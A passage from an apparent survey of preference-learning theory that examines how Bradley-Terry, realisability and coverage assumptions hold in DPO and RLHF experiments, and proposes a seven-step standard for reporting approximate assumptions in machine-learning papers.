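This experiment gives good evidence that the trend holds under ordinary disagreement among annotators, but it barely tests misspecification. Wrong labels are most common on close pairs, where the worse response is nearly as good. The noisy labels satisfy the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and it is the noiseless labels that violate it, because under the model no finite reward gap makes people choose the better response every time.

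The fits also measure the trend's shape but not its height. Because a₀ and b are free parameters, noise could halve every gain without changing the quality of the fit. The proof of the upper bound is the same with and without noise, so it doesn't predict how much noise reduces the gains either. With noisy labels, the data didn't distinguish √(log M) from log M, but they clearly ruled out growth proportional to M or √M. Aouad and colleagues drew the noisy labels only once, so the experiment doesn't show how much the results vary between draws.

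The experiment did violate another assumption, that the true rewards are normally distributed. For four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the true rewards were skewed towards low values. The trend still fitted well, which suggests that it doesn't depend on the exact shape of the distribution.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes annotators in a similar way. Their chance of choosing the better response is σ(b · gap), where b measures their ability and gap is the difference in reward between the two responses, so even a poor annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model with a smaller reward scale. The experiments used Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with open reward models as the annotators. The share of wrong labels ranged from 5% to 38%. Bradley-Terry reward models did better when that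 share was below about 10%, but above that level, classifiers that score each response separately declined less.

One of the paper's theorems gives a lower limit on how often a fitted reward ranks pairs correctly. For this limit to exceed 50%, annotators must be right at least 92.5% of the time on nearly all pairs. The theorem is therefore uninformative at most of the error rates in the experiment, and the gradual decline neither supports nor contradicts it.

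### Cycles and mixtures of annotators

A single reward model can't generate cyclic preferences, so an experiment that tests the single-score assumption has to add the cycles separately. The simulator in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) does this by adding a number γ, between 0 and 4, to the Bradley-Terry log-odds of comparisons along a cycle. With three equally good responses, each response beats the next one in the cycle with probability 2/3 when γ = 0.69 and 0.98 when γ = 4.

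The simulator is convenient for testing the bound on excess risk because the size of the violation is known exactly. If each draw picks the three responses with equal probability, the triangle-curl is 2γ² and the bound is γ²/12. But the simulator is used to test methods for ranking language models, not for training them. Guo's simulations of adversarial departures from the Bradley-Terry model are also about ranking. No experiment appears to have trained a language model on labels with cycles of gradually increasing strength.

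*Users as Annotators* (2025) simulates a mixture of annotators, 60% with an attentiveness of 0.4 and 40% with an attentiveness of 0.98, and its algorithm recovers these values from different starting points. When attentiveness varied continuously, violating the fitted model's assumption of a few discrete levels, the estimates still separated attentive from casual annotators. These simulations only test estimates of attentiveness, so they don't show how much reward a trained policy would lose. They also vary how carefully annotators answer but not what they prefer, and the most serious problems with pooled preferences come from groups that want different things.

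### Uneven comparisons and limited policies

Gopalan and colleagues' simulation with three responses compares a balanced dataset with one lopsided dataset, and Ahmed and colleagues used uneven comparisons in a small grid world. For the three-response example, it is easy to calculate the whole curve. The policy class can't express the true reward, β is 1, labels are unlimited, and the two remaining pairs are equally common:

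| Share of comparisons between responses 1 and 3 | Expected reward after DPO |
|---|---|
| 33% | 1.17 |
| 50% | 1.08 |
| 65% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.91 |
| 95% | 0.85 |

The reward falls steadily, with no abrupt change at 65%, where the policy becomes worse than the reference. The curve would be flat if the policy class could express the true reward, because the fit would then be exact for every pair, however often it appears in the dataset. An experiment that varied only the sampling, with a sufficiently expressive model, would therefore make uneven comparisons look harmless. Violating one assumption at a time is necessary to identify causes, but it can miss losses that appear only when two fail together.

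Shi and colleagues provide both a bound and an experiment for limited models, but the experiment doesn't quite test the bound. Under their bound, DPO's regret is at most the largest error in the implicit reward gap between any two responses, an amplification factor of 1. The experiment used GPT-2 Large and three seeds but only one level of restriction for each model, so it shows which method performs better when a model is limited but not how performance declines as the limit tightens. Freezing a quarter, half and three quarters of the network, and measuring the error in the implicit reward each time, would test the bound.

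The experiments varied the scale of the true reward by factors of 0.4, 1 and 4, with unrestricted models. Online DPO only approximates the RLHF objective, and the approximation error can grow with the reward scale. As predicted, RLHF's advantage increased with the scale.

### Where experiments are missing

The true reward in each of these experiments is itself a model, so it may share weaknesses with the models trained on its labels. Experiments can start from real labels instead, but those already contain an unknown number of errors, so even the 0% column in Luo and colleagues' table includes some wrong labels.

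It is also unclear how the results change with scale. A larger network can fit individual wrong labels more easily, which could make it more sensitive to them, but it may also generalise better from the correct ones. Aouad and colleagues could have provided some evidence on this, but their noisy runs stop at 1.7 billion parameters. The table shows the largest language models for which there are controlled experiments with several violation sizes, and what seems to be missing:

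| Assumption | Largest model trained at several violation sizes | Experiment that seems to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| No random labelling errors | 8 billion parameters for a reward model, 7 billion for a policy | The same error rates in models of tens or hundreds of billions of parameters |
| A single score explains the preferences | None | Training labels with gradually stronger cycles, at any scale |
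| Annotators share the same preferences | None | Groups that disagree more and more, with the policy judged by each group's own reward |
| Realisability | None; 774 million parameters with one level of restriction | Several levels of restriction in the same model |
| Coverage | None | Comparisons that move step by step away from the reference policy's responses |
| Training fully minimises the loss | About 1 billion parameters, with one, two and four passes over the data | Runs that also record how far the loss is above its minimum |

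## How papers should report assumptions that hold only approximately

Anyone who wants to apply a theorem needs to learn from the paper which assumptions it requires, how far they are likely to fail, and how much a failure would weaken the result. Most of the large machine-learning conferences' rules on assumptions concern whether authors state them, not how well they hold.

### What conferences ask authors to disclose

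NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires a checklist with every submission and rejects papers without one. Authors answer each question with yes, no or not applicable, and add a justification of one or two sentences. Reviewers see the answers, and the conference publishes them with the paper. Three questions in the 2026 version bear on assumptions:

- Do the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope? Authors should state important assumptions and limitations there.
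- Does the paper discuss its limitations? Authors should point out strong assumptions, how robust the results are to violations of them, how they might fail in practice and what would follow.
- Does the paper give the full set of assumptions and a complete, correct proof for each theoretical result?

The guidance on limitations lists four kinds of strong assumption, and all four occur in preference learning. Splitting one ranking into several pairs breaks independence. Wrong labels break the assumption of a noiseless setting. Cyclic preferences or a limited network make the model misspecified. The fourth kind is an approximation that holds only locally, such as AuxDPO's, which is accurate only for large β.

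This guidance asks for much of what a reader needs, but authors can answer its questions truthfully without following it. Authors who discuss only how much computation their method needs can still say that they discuss limitations. The question about theory doesn't help either, because a correct theorem satisfies it even if the theorem's assumptions are unrealistic.

NeurIPS also tells reviewers of theory papers to weigh the assumptions against the novelty of the result and the norms of the literature. This is a weak test in preference learning, where the Bradley-Terry model is the norm. An assumption that nearly every earlier paper makes will look appropriate even if nobody has measured how well it holds.

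Among the venues compared here, only NeurIPS asks authors how their results change when an assumption fails. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, asks reviewers whether proofs rest on "reasonable assumptions", without defining reasonable, and whether authors have adequately discussed limitations. Its advisory *paper best practices* include identifying "limitations or technical assumptions". ICLR, a third large conference, strongly encourages a paragraph on reproducibility, which can refer readers to explanations of the assumptions and full proofs in the appendix. These help readers check a proof, but not decide whether it applies to their data. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to conferences on language processing, requires a section titled "Limitations".

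### Whether checklists change what authors write

There is little evidence on whether such rules improve papers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) evaluates a language-model assistant that NeurIPS authors could use with the checklist in 2024. A trial like this can show whether authors find the assistant useful, but not what the checklist achieves, because every submission has to include the checklist and there are no papers without it to compare.

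A more informative study would compare how many theory papers on preference learning quantified how far an assumption fails before and after NeurIPS introduced its guidance. It would also need papers from a venue without the guidance, since reporting habits may have changed everywhere over the same years. No such study seems to exist. Counting limitations sections would be easier but less useful, because a paper can examine one assumption carefully and ignore another.

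### An accuracy guarantee with its limits in the abstract

Wills and colleagues state in their abstract that DPO's accuracy on pairs, which their theorem bounds, is not a complete measure of response quality. Someone who reads only the abstract is therefore unlikely to mistake the theorem for a guarantee of better answers. The paper also lists an estimator of triangle-curl as future work, so readers know that nobody can yet estimate that term for real data.

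They are equally clear that their theorems exclude pairs on which everyone agrees, and they suggest a way to relax this condition.

The main text makes two other assumptions without discussing their failure. One is that the order of two responses doesn't affect which one annotators choose. Some annotators and language-model judges favour the first or second position, but a developer who randomises the order can apply the theorem to the average over both orders.

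The other assumption is that both responses in a pair are independent draws from the same distribution. Developers often compare responses from two different models, and Wills and colleagues don't discuss what happens to their bound on excess risk in that case. A short argument shows that it at most doubles:

- Suppose one model writes the first response and another model independently writes the second. If both responses came instead from an even mixture of the two models, any given pair would occur at least half as often as it does in this dataset.
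- The excess loss on a pair is never negative, so the excess risk of any score on this dataset is at most twice its excess risk on pairs from the mixture.
- The bound for pairs from the mixture is the published one, with triangle-curl and the approximation error measured on responses from the mixture.

The assumption is therefore much less restrictive than it looks, and a developer with comparisons between two models can still use the result. The paper could have told readers this in two sentences.

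### Results for large β and experiments without a stated β

Gopalan and colleagues are open about the main approximation in their October 2025 preprint, which later appeared at ICLR. They state in the introduction that their analysis is accurate for large β, repeat this where the analysis begins, and prove that the approximation errors shrink as β grows.

But they don't give the value of β in their language-model experiments, although they list the batch size, the number of passes over the data and the weights of AuxDPO's penalty terms. They also don't discuss whether the experiments fall in the large-β regime, so readers can't tell whether the theory describes the benchmarked models.

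Readers could not tell from the value of β alone whether it is large enough, because that depends on how quickly the network's log-probabilities change and curve near the reference policy. The preprint does not estimate this for a language model. In the three-response example, the approximation predicts that AuxDPO raises the KL-regularised objective by 0.083 at β = 1, but the true rise is 0.121. At β = 10, the prediction is 0.0083 and the true rise is 0.0087.

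Running RLHF twice, with β doubled in the second run, would give a practical check on the approximation. If the approximation is accurate, doubling β halves the change that RLHF makes to the parameters, which cuts the policy's KL divergence from the reference to about a quarter. In the three-response example, doubling β from 10 to 20 divides the divergence by 4.2, close to the predicted 4, but doubling it from 1 to 2 divides it by 7.3. Developers could run the same check on a language model, since they can estimate its KL divergence. A ratio far from 4 would show that the approximation is inaccurate, though a ratio near 4 would not prove that it is accurate.

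The result on approximation errors relies on bounds on the derivatives of the log-probabilities, but these bounds appear only in the appendix proof. Under the NeurIPS guidance, authors should state or reference such conditions in the theorem.

The other result is that, for large enough β, AuxDPO finds the RLHF parameters up to a small error. As worded, this would also be true of DPO and of an untrained model, because a large β keeps all of them close to the reference policy. In the three-response example with β = 1,000, θ is −0.0005 for RLHF and 0.0004 for DPO on the lopsided dataset. The proof concerns the error in the implicit rewards, where the difference remains, since t, which is β times θ, is −0.5 for RLHF and 0.40 for DPO. The guarantee is meaningful only when the error is measured in units that don't shrink as β grows.

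### An assumption whose failure goes undiscussed

Gopalan and colleagues also assume throughout that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. They state this clearly, but their preprint has no limitations section, and they don't discuss what happens when the assumption fails.

This hardly matters for their example of DPO making a policy worse, because ideal labels only make that failure more convincing.

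AuxDPO's guarantee depends on the assumption, because the offsets cancel the effect of the comparison counts only if some reward fits every pair. If preferences are cyclic, no reward fits them all, so the counts affect the result again.

In the three-response example, response 1 beats response 2, response 2 beats response 3, and response 3 beats response 1, each with probability 2/3. If the dataset compares responses 1 and 2 twice as often as the other pairs, AuxDPO gives θ = 0.13/β and favours response 1. If it compares responses 2 and 3 twice as often as the other pairs, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.07/β and favours response 2. AuxDPO removes the dependence on comparison counts caused by a limited policy class, but not the dependence caused by cyclic preferences. Stating this would help developers see which problem the method solves.

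### A standard for each assumption

The seven steps below are a proposal. No conference requires the full list. The first and last steps are close to what NeurIPS already asks for, and the fifth makes its question about robustness more precise. The other steps follow from the problems that come up when one tries to apply published bounds to real data. For each assumption, authors would:

1. State it in the theorem, specifically enough that a dataset or a model could violate it. "Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model" meets this requirement, and "standard assumptions hold" does not.
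2. Identify the step of the proof that uses it.
3. Define a violation size, including its units, whether it is an average or a maximum, and over which responses.
4. Estimate the violation size for the data and models in the paper, or explain why they cannot.
5. Give a bound on how much of the guarantee is lost at that violation size, or state that they know of none.
6. Report an experiment that varies the violation from zero upwards, or state that they have not run one.
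7. Write the abstract so that it claims no more than the first six steps support.

The second step takes a few words and can save readers a lot of work. In Gopalan and colleagues' preprint, it would show that the guarantee for AuxDPO needs Bradley-Terry labels but the warning about DPO doesn't.

The third step prevents readers from substituting an average error on the training pairs into a bound that depends on the largest error over all responses.

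For the fifth step, authors should put a realistic number into the bound, because it can be hard to see from a formula how weak a guarantee is. The factor of 75,000 in Hong and colleagues' bound for false beliefs is an example.

Authors could list only the assumptions whose failure would make a claim in the abstract false or misleading, rather than every technical condition. For most theorems about DPO, that leaves three to five.

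### One claim before and after

Suppose a paper introduces a new training loss, and its abstract contains this sentence:

> Our method provably recovers the optimal policy.

The paper, the method and all the numbers in this example are invented. The method's theorem assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the policy class contains the RLHF-optimal policy, and that training fully minimises a logistic loss. Under these conditions, the trained policy converges to the RLHF-optimal policy as the number of comparisons grows.

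After following the first six steps, the authors could put the results in a table:

| Assumption | Where the proof uses it | Violation size | Effect on the guarantee | Controlled test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model | To turn label probabilities into reward gaps | Triangle-curl; no estimate, because the dataset has only one pair per prompt | Adds at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl to the lowest reachable excess risk; no bound given for the policy | With a known reward, reversing 10% of labels loses 12% of the improvement over the reference policy, and reversing 20% loses 27% |
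| The policy class contains the RLHF-optimal policy | To replace the reward with the implicit reward | Largest error in any reward gap; 0.3 among 1,000 sampled responses with a known reward, unknown for other responses | The KL-regularised objective falls short of the best value by at most this error | None |
| Training fully minimises the loss | To apply the theorem to the trained model | Final loss minus its minimum; at least 0.02, because a longer run reached a loss 0.02 lower | Adds the same amount to the excess risk; no bound given for the policy | One, two and four passes over the data |

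The table shows that the theorem says nothing definite about the trained language model. Two of the three violation sizes have no upper estimate, and the third covers only a sample of responses. The revised abstract reflects this:

> If labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and the network can represent the RLHF-optimal policy, our method converges to that policy as the number of comparisons grows. In simulations with a known reward, reversing 10% of the labels reduced the improvement over the reference policy by 12%. We cannot estimate how far our human data depart from the Bradley-Terry model.

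The new version replaces "optimal" with "RLHF-optimal", because the policy is optimal only for an objective that includes the KL penalty. It also separates the theorem from the simulation, because the original sentence could lead readers to think that the authors had proved something about the model they trained.

The controlled test in the first row used random reversals, which are only one way to violate the Bradley-Terry model. We can therefore infer little from its 12% loss about cyclic preferences or groups of annotators who want different things. The paper should name the kind of violation it tested, as the revised abstract does.

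### Whether the standard would produce boilerplate

The proposal makes it harder for authors to respond with stock phrases such as "our assumptions may not hold in practice", which they might do with any new requirement and can already do with the existing question about limitations. The size of a violation needs a unit and a number, and both depend on the paper's own data.

Authors can more easily abuse the options to report that an estimate or a bound is missing, and "We cannot estimate this" could become a stock phrase too. Asking for the reason helps because readers can check it, for example by looking at whether a dataset really has only one pair per prompt. Some authors will still copy the easiest answers from earlier papers. Even then, a table full of missing estimates shows readers that the theorem has no demonstrated connection to the experiments.

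### Whether reviewers punish candour

Authors may fear that reviewers will use a list of weaknesses as grounds for rejection. NeurIPS promises to instruct reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations. It also argues that it is worse for authors if reviewers discover a limitation that the paper doesn't acknowledge. ICML tells reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations, as NeurIPS did in 2025.

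Reviewers may not follow the conferences' instructions, and even a reviewer who does can give a paper a lower score because the weakness it discloses makes the result seem less important. Sometimes the lower score is right, since a theorem that can't apply to any realistic dataset is less significant than its abstract might suggest. It is unfair when a candid paper scores lower than an equally limited paper that doesn't mention the problem.

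Public reviews could provide some evidence on how often this happens. ICML publishes the reviews of accepted papers, but those of rejected papers only if the authors agree, so the sample probably leaves out many of the papers that candour harmed most. Conferences have all the reviews and could study the question.

Requiring the same table in every theory paper would also reduce the risk to individual authors, because a reviewer couldn't treat missing estimates as a special weakness of one paper. This favors a conference rule over voluntary disclosure, but conferences should run a trial first because there is little evidence that checklists work.

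### Whether there is enough space

Some authors have limited space. ICML allows eight pages for the main body and NeurIPS allows nine, and at least one NeurIPS track counts the limitations section towards that limit. Both conferences allow long appendices, so authors can put the full table there.

NeurIPS requires a paper to make sense without its appendix, and considers it inappropriate to put critical experiments that support the main claims there. The main text would therefore need to summarise any large violation of an assumption and any controlled test that the abstract relies on. Authors could use the checklist, which doesn't count towards the page limit, to point readers to the table.

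The most important change is to state the assumptions in the claim itself. "Under Bradley-Terry preferences and a sufficiently expressive network, our method recovers the RLHF-optimal policy" is only seven words longer than the original claim. Conferences could also follow ACL Rolling Review, which doesn't count the limitations section toward the page limit.

### Whether clean theorems should need any of this

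Many theorists would object that an exact theorem is a contribution in its own right, and that requiring papers to study violations of their assumptions would slow theory down. NeurIPS supports part of this view, because it tells reviewers not to penalise theory papers for a lack of experiments. If the field refused to publish idealised results, it would lose work such as the derivation of DPO.

The objection is a good reason not to require degradation bounds or controlled tests for publication. Requiring them might also encourage authors to prove bounds that are technically valid but far too large to use. The proposal therefore allows authors to report that they have no estimate, bound or experiment. The table for a purely theoretical paper could take only a few lines.

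The objection doesn't justify leaving the assumptions out of the abstract. "DPO recovers the RLHF policy if the policy class contains it" is as clean a theorem as the version without the condition, and it is true. Leaving open how a guarantee degrades when its assumptions hold only approximately can also be useful to other researchers, because ICML lists removing restrictive assumptions as a form of originality. Stating exactly where a proof needs an assumption makes that follow-up work easier.
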